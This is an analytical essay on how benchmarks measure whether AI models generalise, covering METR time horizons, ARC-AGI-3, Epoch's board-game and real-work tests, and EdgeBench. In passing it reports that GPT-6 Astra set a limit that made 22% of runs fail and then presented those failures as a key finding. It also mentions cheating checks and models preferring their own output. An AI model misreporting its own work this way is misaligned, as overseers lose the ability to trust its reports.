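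The experiments on long execution suggest that reliability might not stay constant because earlier errors can lead to more. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a running total, models made more errors of their own, but those that reason at length before each answer were unaffected. Earlier mistakes are therefore a less likely cause of the collapse in the reasoning models Apple tested, although those models had to write the whole list of moves in one answer, while models in the running-total test could reason again at every turn.

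### From moves to hours

Most work does not divide into equal steps that can be counted like moves in a puzzle, so METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or security first attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, with tools and a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

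Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. If P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for better models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting P to one half makes the left side zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

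METR only uses tasks that can't be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor model for such tasks because its hundredth move is no harder to work out than its first.

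A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance can differ widely from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Local skill would produce this pattern if the training data covered only some of the tasks. Broad skill would also produce it if the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

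### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler reading of METR's results. Perhaps a model has some fixed chance of failing in each minute of (human) working time, in the way that a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. If h is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 0.5^(t/h)

On this reading, long tasks are hard only because they give the model more chances to fail, so the decline would not be evidence that the model had left its training distribution.

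The evidence does not fit the simplest version. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a blog post that draws on experience at METR, reports that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. It adds that models have different horizons in different fields, which a single failure rate cannot explain. Raising t/h to a power k below 1 allows for a falling rate. The table compares three curves for a model with a two-hour horizon, using illustrative values of k = 0.6 and β = 0.6.

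| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

With a constant failure rate, the model almost never completes a 16-hour task, while with a falling rate it succeeds about one time in eleven. The falling-rate and logistic curves are so close between 30 minutes and eight hours that telling them apart would take a great many tasks. They differ more at the high reliability a permit office would want. The model succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of 104 seconds with the constant rate, 36 seconds on the logistic curve and six seconds with the falling rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more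 tasks, and very short ones.

A model's failure rate can fall over time even if its chance of failing in each hour stays the same on every task, because the harder tasks tend to fail early and drop out. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour it fails on 27.5% of all tasks. Most of those are the harder ones, so the remaining tasks are mainly easy, and the failure rate drops to about 20% in the second hour and 15% in the third. GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, so this effect probably explains at least part of the fall in its failure rate.

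### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* gives possible explanations based on length itself or on something that comes with it. For each explanation, the last column of the table adds a change that should help if it is right.

| Explanation | Why long tasks would suffer | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | A one-minute coding task has a clear right answer, while an eight-hour one involves taste in design | Specifying the long task in full |
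| Specialised knowledge | Long tasks more often need procedures that are hard to look up | Supplying the procedure |
| Random slips | More actions give more chances to go wrong | Checking and correcting each stage |
| Distribution shift, or the model's own mistakes | Models trained mostly on short tasks, and errors in the record may lead to more errors | Practice on long tasks, or a corrected record |
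| Management of time and resources | The model has to ration hours and computing power, and drop approaches that are failing | A schedule, with reminders of the time left |

The post says random slips are definitely part of the explanation. According to the post, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain much in METR's own tests, since models seem to know the relevant fields well, but it could matter more in other work. The post also suggests that poor time management gets too little attention. Models are bad at estimating how long they take, and often persist with an approach that isn't working.

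Distribution shift is plausible because short tasks are easier to create and cheaper to train on. A 16-hour task may take tens of millions of tokens, probably far more than anything the model was trained on. A reader commenting under the post suggests that if every training task fits inside the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), training never rewards the note-taking that longer tasks require.

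To separate distribution shift from the other explanations, a tester has to change only the length. Suppose the permit model misses a flood problem on page 850 of the hospital application. The town could first give it only that page and a correct summary of the rest. If the model still misses the problem, length is not the cause, and the model may lack the knowledge or judgement. If it finds the problem, the town could restore the full record and correct any earlier mistakes in it. If the model still finds the problem, that would suggest the mistakes caused the original miss. If it misses the problem again, the model does worse after a long record even when the record is right, as Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total test.

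Even then, the cause could be distribution shift, meaning too little training on texts of that length, or a limit in how the network handles long texts. A developer could find out which by training two copies of the model, one on long applications and the other on the same amount of text in short applications, an equal-sized control like the one in the cyclone experiment. If distribution shift is the cause, the first copy should improve on page 850 and the second should not, while both do equally well on single pages.

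### What a time horizon measures

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that can rise at different speeds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

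Between about two and 30 minutes the curve was almost flat, so in that range a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for a model. Elsewhere the curve was close to a straight line. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did on all 12 measures the researchers tried. The gain was greatest for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

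Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs are far from independent. The standard fit implies that if they were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

They also estimated α, a measure of a model's general ability that isn't expressed in hours. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

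The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through the calculation. The estimated pace of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might also change the estimated pace of growth.

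The choice of tasks matters as much as their timing. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The collection has few tasks that the best models fail, so estimates at the top of the range are very imprecise. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection.

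The main weakness of time horizons as evidence of generalisation is that the time a task takes a human does not measure its distance from the training data. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only six tasks were in the range from two to four hours, and that most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could lengthen its horizon without making it better at other work of the same length. One would therefore expect longer horizons whether models are acquiring general methods or developers are adding practice in the fields that METR tests.

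The time a task takes people may not predict whether models succeed in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat its analysis on video-understanding tasks, where task length had little to do with models' success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizon estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were converted from a capability index rather than measured directly, and the companies' tasks were messier, so the ratios combine several differences. They are still too large to assume that a horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to office work without a separate test.

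### Why measurement is getting harder

As models improve, testers need longer tasks, which take more time to write, try out on people and score. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to go beyond the present maximum of about 30 hours. Even if METR managed it, the relationship between human time and difficulty might flatten again or steepen among the new tasks, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

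*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November, reports that models are improving rapidly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

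The philosophy result is easier to interpret than the test-design result because it includes a human comparison. We can't judge how bad it is to produce no useful test designs without knowing how many human designs the same researchers would have accepted. Neither result separates the difficulty of judgement from the effect of distribution shift, because models have also had less practice at tasks that need judgement. Developers have done most of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, whereas tasks that need judgement are hard to score automatically.

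## Games and environments the model has not seen

The puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used came with complete rules, and METR tells the model what it has to do in each task. Much real work starts with less instruction. A new permit officer, for example, has to find out which forms applicants always get wrong and which of the chief's comments are orders. To test how well a model learns in such conditions, researchers often use games with unstated rules. The player has to find out by trial and error which actions are possible, what each one does and what counts as winning. If the rules are new, the player can't have memorised the solution, and one that does much better at the end than at the start has probably learned something while playing.

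In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which gives a theoretical reason to test models on unfamiliar games. On this view, skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice. A chess program that has played a hundred million games may beat a person who has played a thousand, but the person learned more from each game. A test of intelligence should therefore use tasks that nobody has practised and measure how much experience the test-taker needs to learn them.

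### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this idea, and the third, ARC-AGI-3, was the first to use interactive games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, and as efficiently as they do.

The benchmark consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games, each with several levels, played on a two-dimensional grid without instructions. In one game, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that turning the container the right way before dipping it will reproduce a small picture in the corner. The designers left out cultural knowledge, so players can rely only on basic notions such as objects and movement. A model receives each frame as text, so the visual perception errors behind most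 wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of very easy questions, should matter little here.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, to find out how quickly people learn the games. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, and completing only the first level earns very little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, failed the second, and scored 2.04% for the game.

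At least two people solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline is also fairly demanding because it excludes anyone who failed to complete the level.

Anyone can play the 25 games in the public set. ARC Prize takes its main scores from a semi-private set of games that it does not publish. These games are not fully private, because testing a commercial model on them means sending every frame to the developer's servers.

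### Scores below 1%

In the first results, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' games and found three common kinds of failure.

The models' most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth step how to rotate the container and how to dip it, but never combined the two. The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. A model could even complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed its 37-action level while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes,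 and the model never recovered from its mistaken theory.

These scores look like a collapse, because models that could work on software for hours made almost no progress in simple games that some untrained people could finish. The confusion with Tetris also fits the local-skill hypothesis that a model treats an unfamiliar task as the nearest familiar one.

### What the harness threw away

In July, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found this odd because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so it looked at how the benchmark's harness handled the model's memory. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two problems.

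The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. At each turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early observations.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

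OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the result is hard to dismiss. Neither setting gives the model any information about the game that it did not find itself, and human testers also remember their recent reasoning. The extra 25 points therefore reflect an ability that the model already had but the original harness suppressed.

This weakens the earlier evidence of collapse. A model that loses its reasoning after every action will tend to finish a level without learning from it and keep reconsidering which game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. It is uncertain how much of GPT-5.5's failure came from the harness, because OpenAI reported the comparison only for the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Forgetting also can't explain why a model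 mistakes a new game for Breakout at first sight, since it has not yet lost any reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

By September the benchmark was nearly solved. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

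| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. Switching from the standard harness to one that preserves the model's memory raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. Effort hardly matters when memory is preserved, but the score depends heavily on it with the standard harness, presumably because the model has to reconstruct so much at every turn.

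The bottom row suggests that something besides preserved reasoning also helps. If the "none" setting really turns reasoning off, there is no reasoning to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from better handling of the conversation's history.

The model itself had also improved. Without the memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Some of that rise could come from changes in the standard harness, since OpenAI's description of it in July differs slightly from ARC Prize's in September, but small changes are unlikely to account for 55 percentage points.

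Astra also learned from less experience than people did. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models could solve the games.

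The recordings show that Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented as it played, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate trial with a more advanced harness, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the results of that trial as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

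ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The standard harness allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter gives better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a failure with the standard harness may only mean that the model kept poor notes.

### New skill, or practice on similar games?

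GPT-6 Astra had presumably never seen the semi-private games, and each has its own rules. A model that only retrieved stored solutions would have failed them. But the games share a format, which anyone can study in the 25 public ones. A developer could generate thousands of grid games with hidden rules, have a program score the model's play, and use the games for reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng describes developers doing something similar when they build simulated websites to teach models to use a browser. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on generated games.

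After such practice, the model would still have to discover the rules of each new game, and doing that in fewer actions than most successful human players is a real skill. But it would be a skill at discovering rules in small grid games, and the practice would weaken Chollet's comparison with people, who had played no ARC-AGI-3 games before the test. In terms of the shifts described earlier, the semi-private games have new rules but are not a new kind of task.

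Suppose an analyst gives Astra's result a probability of 0.6 if the model has broad skill, and 0.3 if its skill is local but it practised on similar games. The result then only doubles the odds of broad skill. If the analyst knew the model had never practised on anything similar, the second probability might be 0.02, and the same result would multiply the odds by 30. Much of the benchmark's value as evidence therefore depends on whether the model practised on similar games, which the developer knows but outsiders don't.

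ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most work. An improvement that also appeared in games with a different format would be better evidence.

### The same board game, ten times over

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The research group Epoch AI chose it for a benchmark, EBR-bench, because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and takes a lot of practice to master. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours and contain 21 objectives. The model gets the rulebook, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, so it has to learn how to play well but doesn't have to work out the rules.

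Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Models played the game 10 or 30 times in a row. They could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 out of 21.

One reason was poor tactics. When a player suffers "fatigue", cards leave the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also explored too little. They could choose among 32 broad types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

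Epoch then gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives with it but still did not come close to the expert, so they had difficulty carrying out a strategy as well as discovering one. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* takes the results as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It argues that focused training could plausibly improve play, so developers had probably not provided any. That is a reasonable reading, but the harness may also have contributed to the results. Models have to compress their record many times in each run, and the paper reports that the timing makes a large difference. When they compressed it earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, which is nearly three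 objectives and about as much as it gained from expert advice, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, also criticised the set-up in July. It found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and it suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined, saying that keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure.

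Flat scores over one run are hard to interpret when they vary a lot from one playthrough to the next. In late July, Epoch therefore introduced a learning score:

learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

The second term comes from separate runs in which the model plays only twice and tries to score as high as possible from the start. A model that achieves 9 objectives without practice and 12 after eight practice playthroughs has a learning score of 3. A model that achieves 12 both times has a learning score of zero, even though its final play is just as good.

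Subtracting the unpractised score also gives some protection against contamination. If a later model has read about Earthborne Rangers during training, that should raise both its practised and unpractised scores. The protection fails near the top of the scale, because a model that starts at 19 objectives can gain at most two.

Scores on the game jumped when GPT-6 Astra came out. According to a summary of an October report on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had exploited its full power. Epoch banned it because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick.

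The exploit is still some evidence of ability on an unfamiliar task. The best human player in Epoch's study used the same card, and a model is unlikely to have memorised a strategy that the testers had not planned for. However, the exploit is weak evidence of learning from practice, because a model could also find it by reading the card carefully before its first game.

The clearest signs of learning came later. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. By December, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 is not among them, so its gain of five was probably not in the standard setting.

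The table shows how much play lies behind each of these findings. The last column gives Epoch's usual number of runs at the time.

| Finding | Playthroughs per run | Runs per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July: no improvement with practice | 10 or 30 | 1 to 3 |
| End of July: learning scores around zero or negative | 10 or 18, against 2 | At least 10 |
| October: Astra exploits a card | 10 | 5 (10 for older models) |
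| October: Opus 5.5 gains five objectives in one setting | 10, against 2 | 5 |
| By December: three models improve substantially | 10 | 5 |

With only five runs, one or two lucky ones can noticeably raise the average, so the exact size of the latest gains is uncertain. But luck alone is unlikely to produce substantial gains in three models at once.

The human comparison is based on 13 people, who could spend up to 60 hours on the game. Their learning score is the difference between their last two playthroughs and their first two, and they knew the first two would not count. If they took those first games less seriously, the score exaggerates how much they learned, and the models are even closer to people than they appear. Epoch saw no sign in the records that anyone had wasted the early games.

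The change between July and December counts against the view that models can't learn an unfamiliar task from notes and practice. It also supports the argument that Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 did not come only from training on grid puzzles, since Astra did far better than its predecessors at a long card game, and models from three companies now show some learning at that game. Developers may have trained all of these models on long tasks that reward good notes. If so, the models learned a way of learning during training, and it carried over to a game they are unlikely to have practised much.

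### Twelve hours on one task

Games are convenient for experiments, but few jobs involve playing them. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much models improve while working on a task. Most of its 134 tasks are closer to paid work, covering science, software, optimisation, professional documents and formal mathematics. It also includes eight games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. A model works for at least 12 hours, can test its ideas locally, and can submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments. In the professional tasks, the comments resemble rounds of review by a client.

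Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made three attempts at each task. When the researchers averaged the best score so far over all 134 tasks, it followed a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the curve's ceiling, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β is how steeply it rises. For example, a ceiling of 55 points, a halfway time of 48 minutes and β = 1 give scores of 39.3 after two hours, 45.8 after four and 51.6 after twelve. Opus 4.8's actual scores were 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3. On this curve, the model would gain fewer than four more points however long it continued. A curve fitted to only the first six and a half hours also predicted scores for the rest of the twelve hours to within one point.

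The average curve is smooth, but progress on a single task often stalled for hours and then jumped. For example, a GPT-5.5 agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data made 224 submissions, of which only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The exact formula also matters less than the good fit suggests, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. A forecaster can use such a curve to predict the average over many tasks, but it would be of little use for predicting how one model will progress in one permit office.

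A model that keeps guessing will sometimes beat its best score, so a rising best score doesn't prove that it is learning. To test for learning, *EdgeBench* gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts that started from scratch. The continuous runs scored 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1. *EdgeBench* attributes the difference to accumulated experience, but part of it may come from the loss of unfinished work. A model that has to discard a half-written program every two hours will finish less, even if it learns nothing from writing it. A better test would separate the two causes by deleting the work but keeping the model's notes, or by keeping the work and deleting the notes.

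The researchers also compared models of different ages on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same, so that later gains would depend less on prior knowledge. Over two hours, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). This fits the later results from ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench, although most of the 134 tasks are in fields such as programming where models have had plenty of training. The eight games were meant to be furthest from the training data. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 39 on them and about 66 on software, but the scores are hard to compare because the scoring rules differ.

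### A game and its sequel

A model is less likely to have practised an obscure game, and very unlikely to have practised one released after its training data ends. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card-based strategy game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This was a single success that someone chose to show, so it establishes that the model could win but not how often.

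Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report win rates that Epoch AI measured for models playing Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and much discussed online, and its sequel. The models had to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the original at the basic difficulty. The table shows win rates at the hardest setting of each game.

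| Player | Slay the Spire | Slay the Spire 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | about 95% |

Astra did better at the sequel than at the original, but so did people, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The human results can serve as a rough control for difficulty. Top players' odds of winning were about 3.4 times as high in the sequel as in the original, and Astra's were about 2.6 times as high. Knowing less about the sequel may have hurt Astra a little, but the human win rates are estimates, and a small error in them would erase the difference. Astra's performance certainly did not collapse, and Mantell and Stewart conclude that the models' scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge.

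A sequel is a mild test because it keeps much of the original's design. A model that has read ten years of advice about building decks can apply much of it to new cards. The town's invented building code would be a similar test, with new rules in a familiar kind of document. The gap between Astra and the best human players is far larger than any effect of switching games, and it exists even in the game that models know well.

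## Real work and research held back from the model

Unlike a game, which has rules that determine the winner, a permit report needs an experienced officer to judge whether it is good enough to send out. The most direct way to test whether a model can do such work is to give it some and have the people who normally check the work mark the result.

Benchmarks that imitate office work can be misleading. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked AI agents to do three pieces of work that he and his colleagues had already done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports the results and Ho's forecasts of when an AI will succeed.

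| Task | What the agents produced | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
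| Move an article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The agents failed at all three tasks. Their failure is weak evidence against GDPval, because Ho picked tasks he expected to be hard, spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, and used Claude rather than GPT-5.2 for the first two. The results still led Epoch to try the same thing on a larger scale.

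### What makes a test held out

The answers to Ho's first two tasks were already public, because Epoch had published both the interface and the article. A stricter test requires that the model can't have learned the task or its answer in training and can't look them up. For example, if the town tested a model on an old application, it would have to make sure the council's decision was not online.

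The work should also be something that somebody needed. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reports that professionals invented the tasks for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. Language models then helped make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how closely the final tasks resemble the professionals' jobs.

How the work is marked also matters. Benchmarks have to produce scores quickly and often, which favours well-defined tasks with definite answers. An employer judges whether the work is good enough to use, and should apply the same standard whether a person or a model did it.

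A held-out task can still closely resemble the training data. The town's 200 old applications are probably much like those other towns have published, so success on them would be useful to the town but only weak evidence of broad skill. Testing a commercial model on them would also mean showing them to its developer, as with the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

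*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a larger version of Ho's experiment. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about the same context as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

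Epoch graded the output against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Full marks would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

Hong and colleagues point out that a model that scores 65% on the rubric may not be 65% of the way to automating the work, because it may be meeting the easier requirements. A model could fill in nearly every field of a permit report correctly and still approve a house on a flood plain. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but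 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

Unfamiliar subject matter does not explain these mistakes well, because Epoch publishes many charts and reports and the models have probably trained on some of them. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to design an informative experiment or decide what a result meant. That could be because their judgement is weak in general, or because developers have given them less practice at such work.

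Eleven tasks can't establish much about office work in general. If a model has failed all of 11 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 24%, since

(1 − 0.24)¹¹ ≈ 0.05

and a model with that success rate would therefore fail all 11 about one time in twenty. Nor were the tasks random. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. With that task included, the model would have passed one in 12. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model passes them, the remaining ones will always make models look unable to do its work. A new employee would also usually get comments on a first draft, so a single attempt without help is a harsher test than the job.

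Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

A gap of 17 points is large, but its size is uncertain. Suppose the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difference over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a 95% range of about 4 to 30 points. So the gap is probably real for work like Epoch's, but another employer might find a much smaller gap or find that the other model does better.

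Two models can tie on an index because their strengths in different fields cancel out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found offsetting strengths in an earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but scored three points below it in software engineering. An employer whose work uses one model's strengths would see a gap that the index doesn't show.

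The models in the November test also showed specific weaknesses in research. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a risk for any town that plans to have a model check reports the model wrote. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

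### Two unpublished papers

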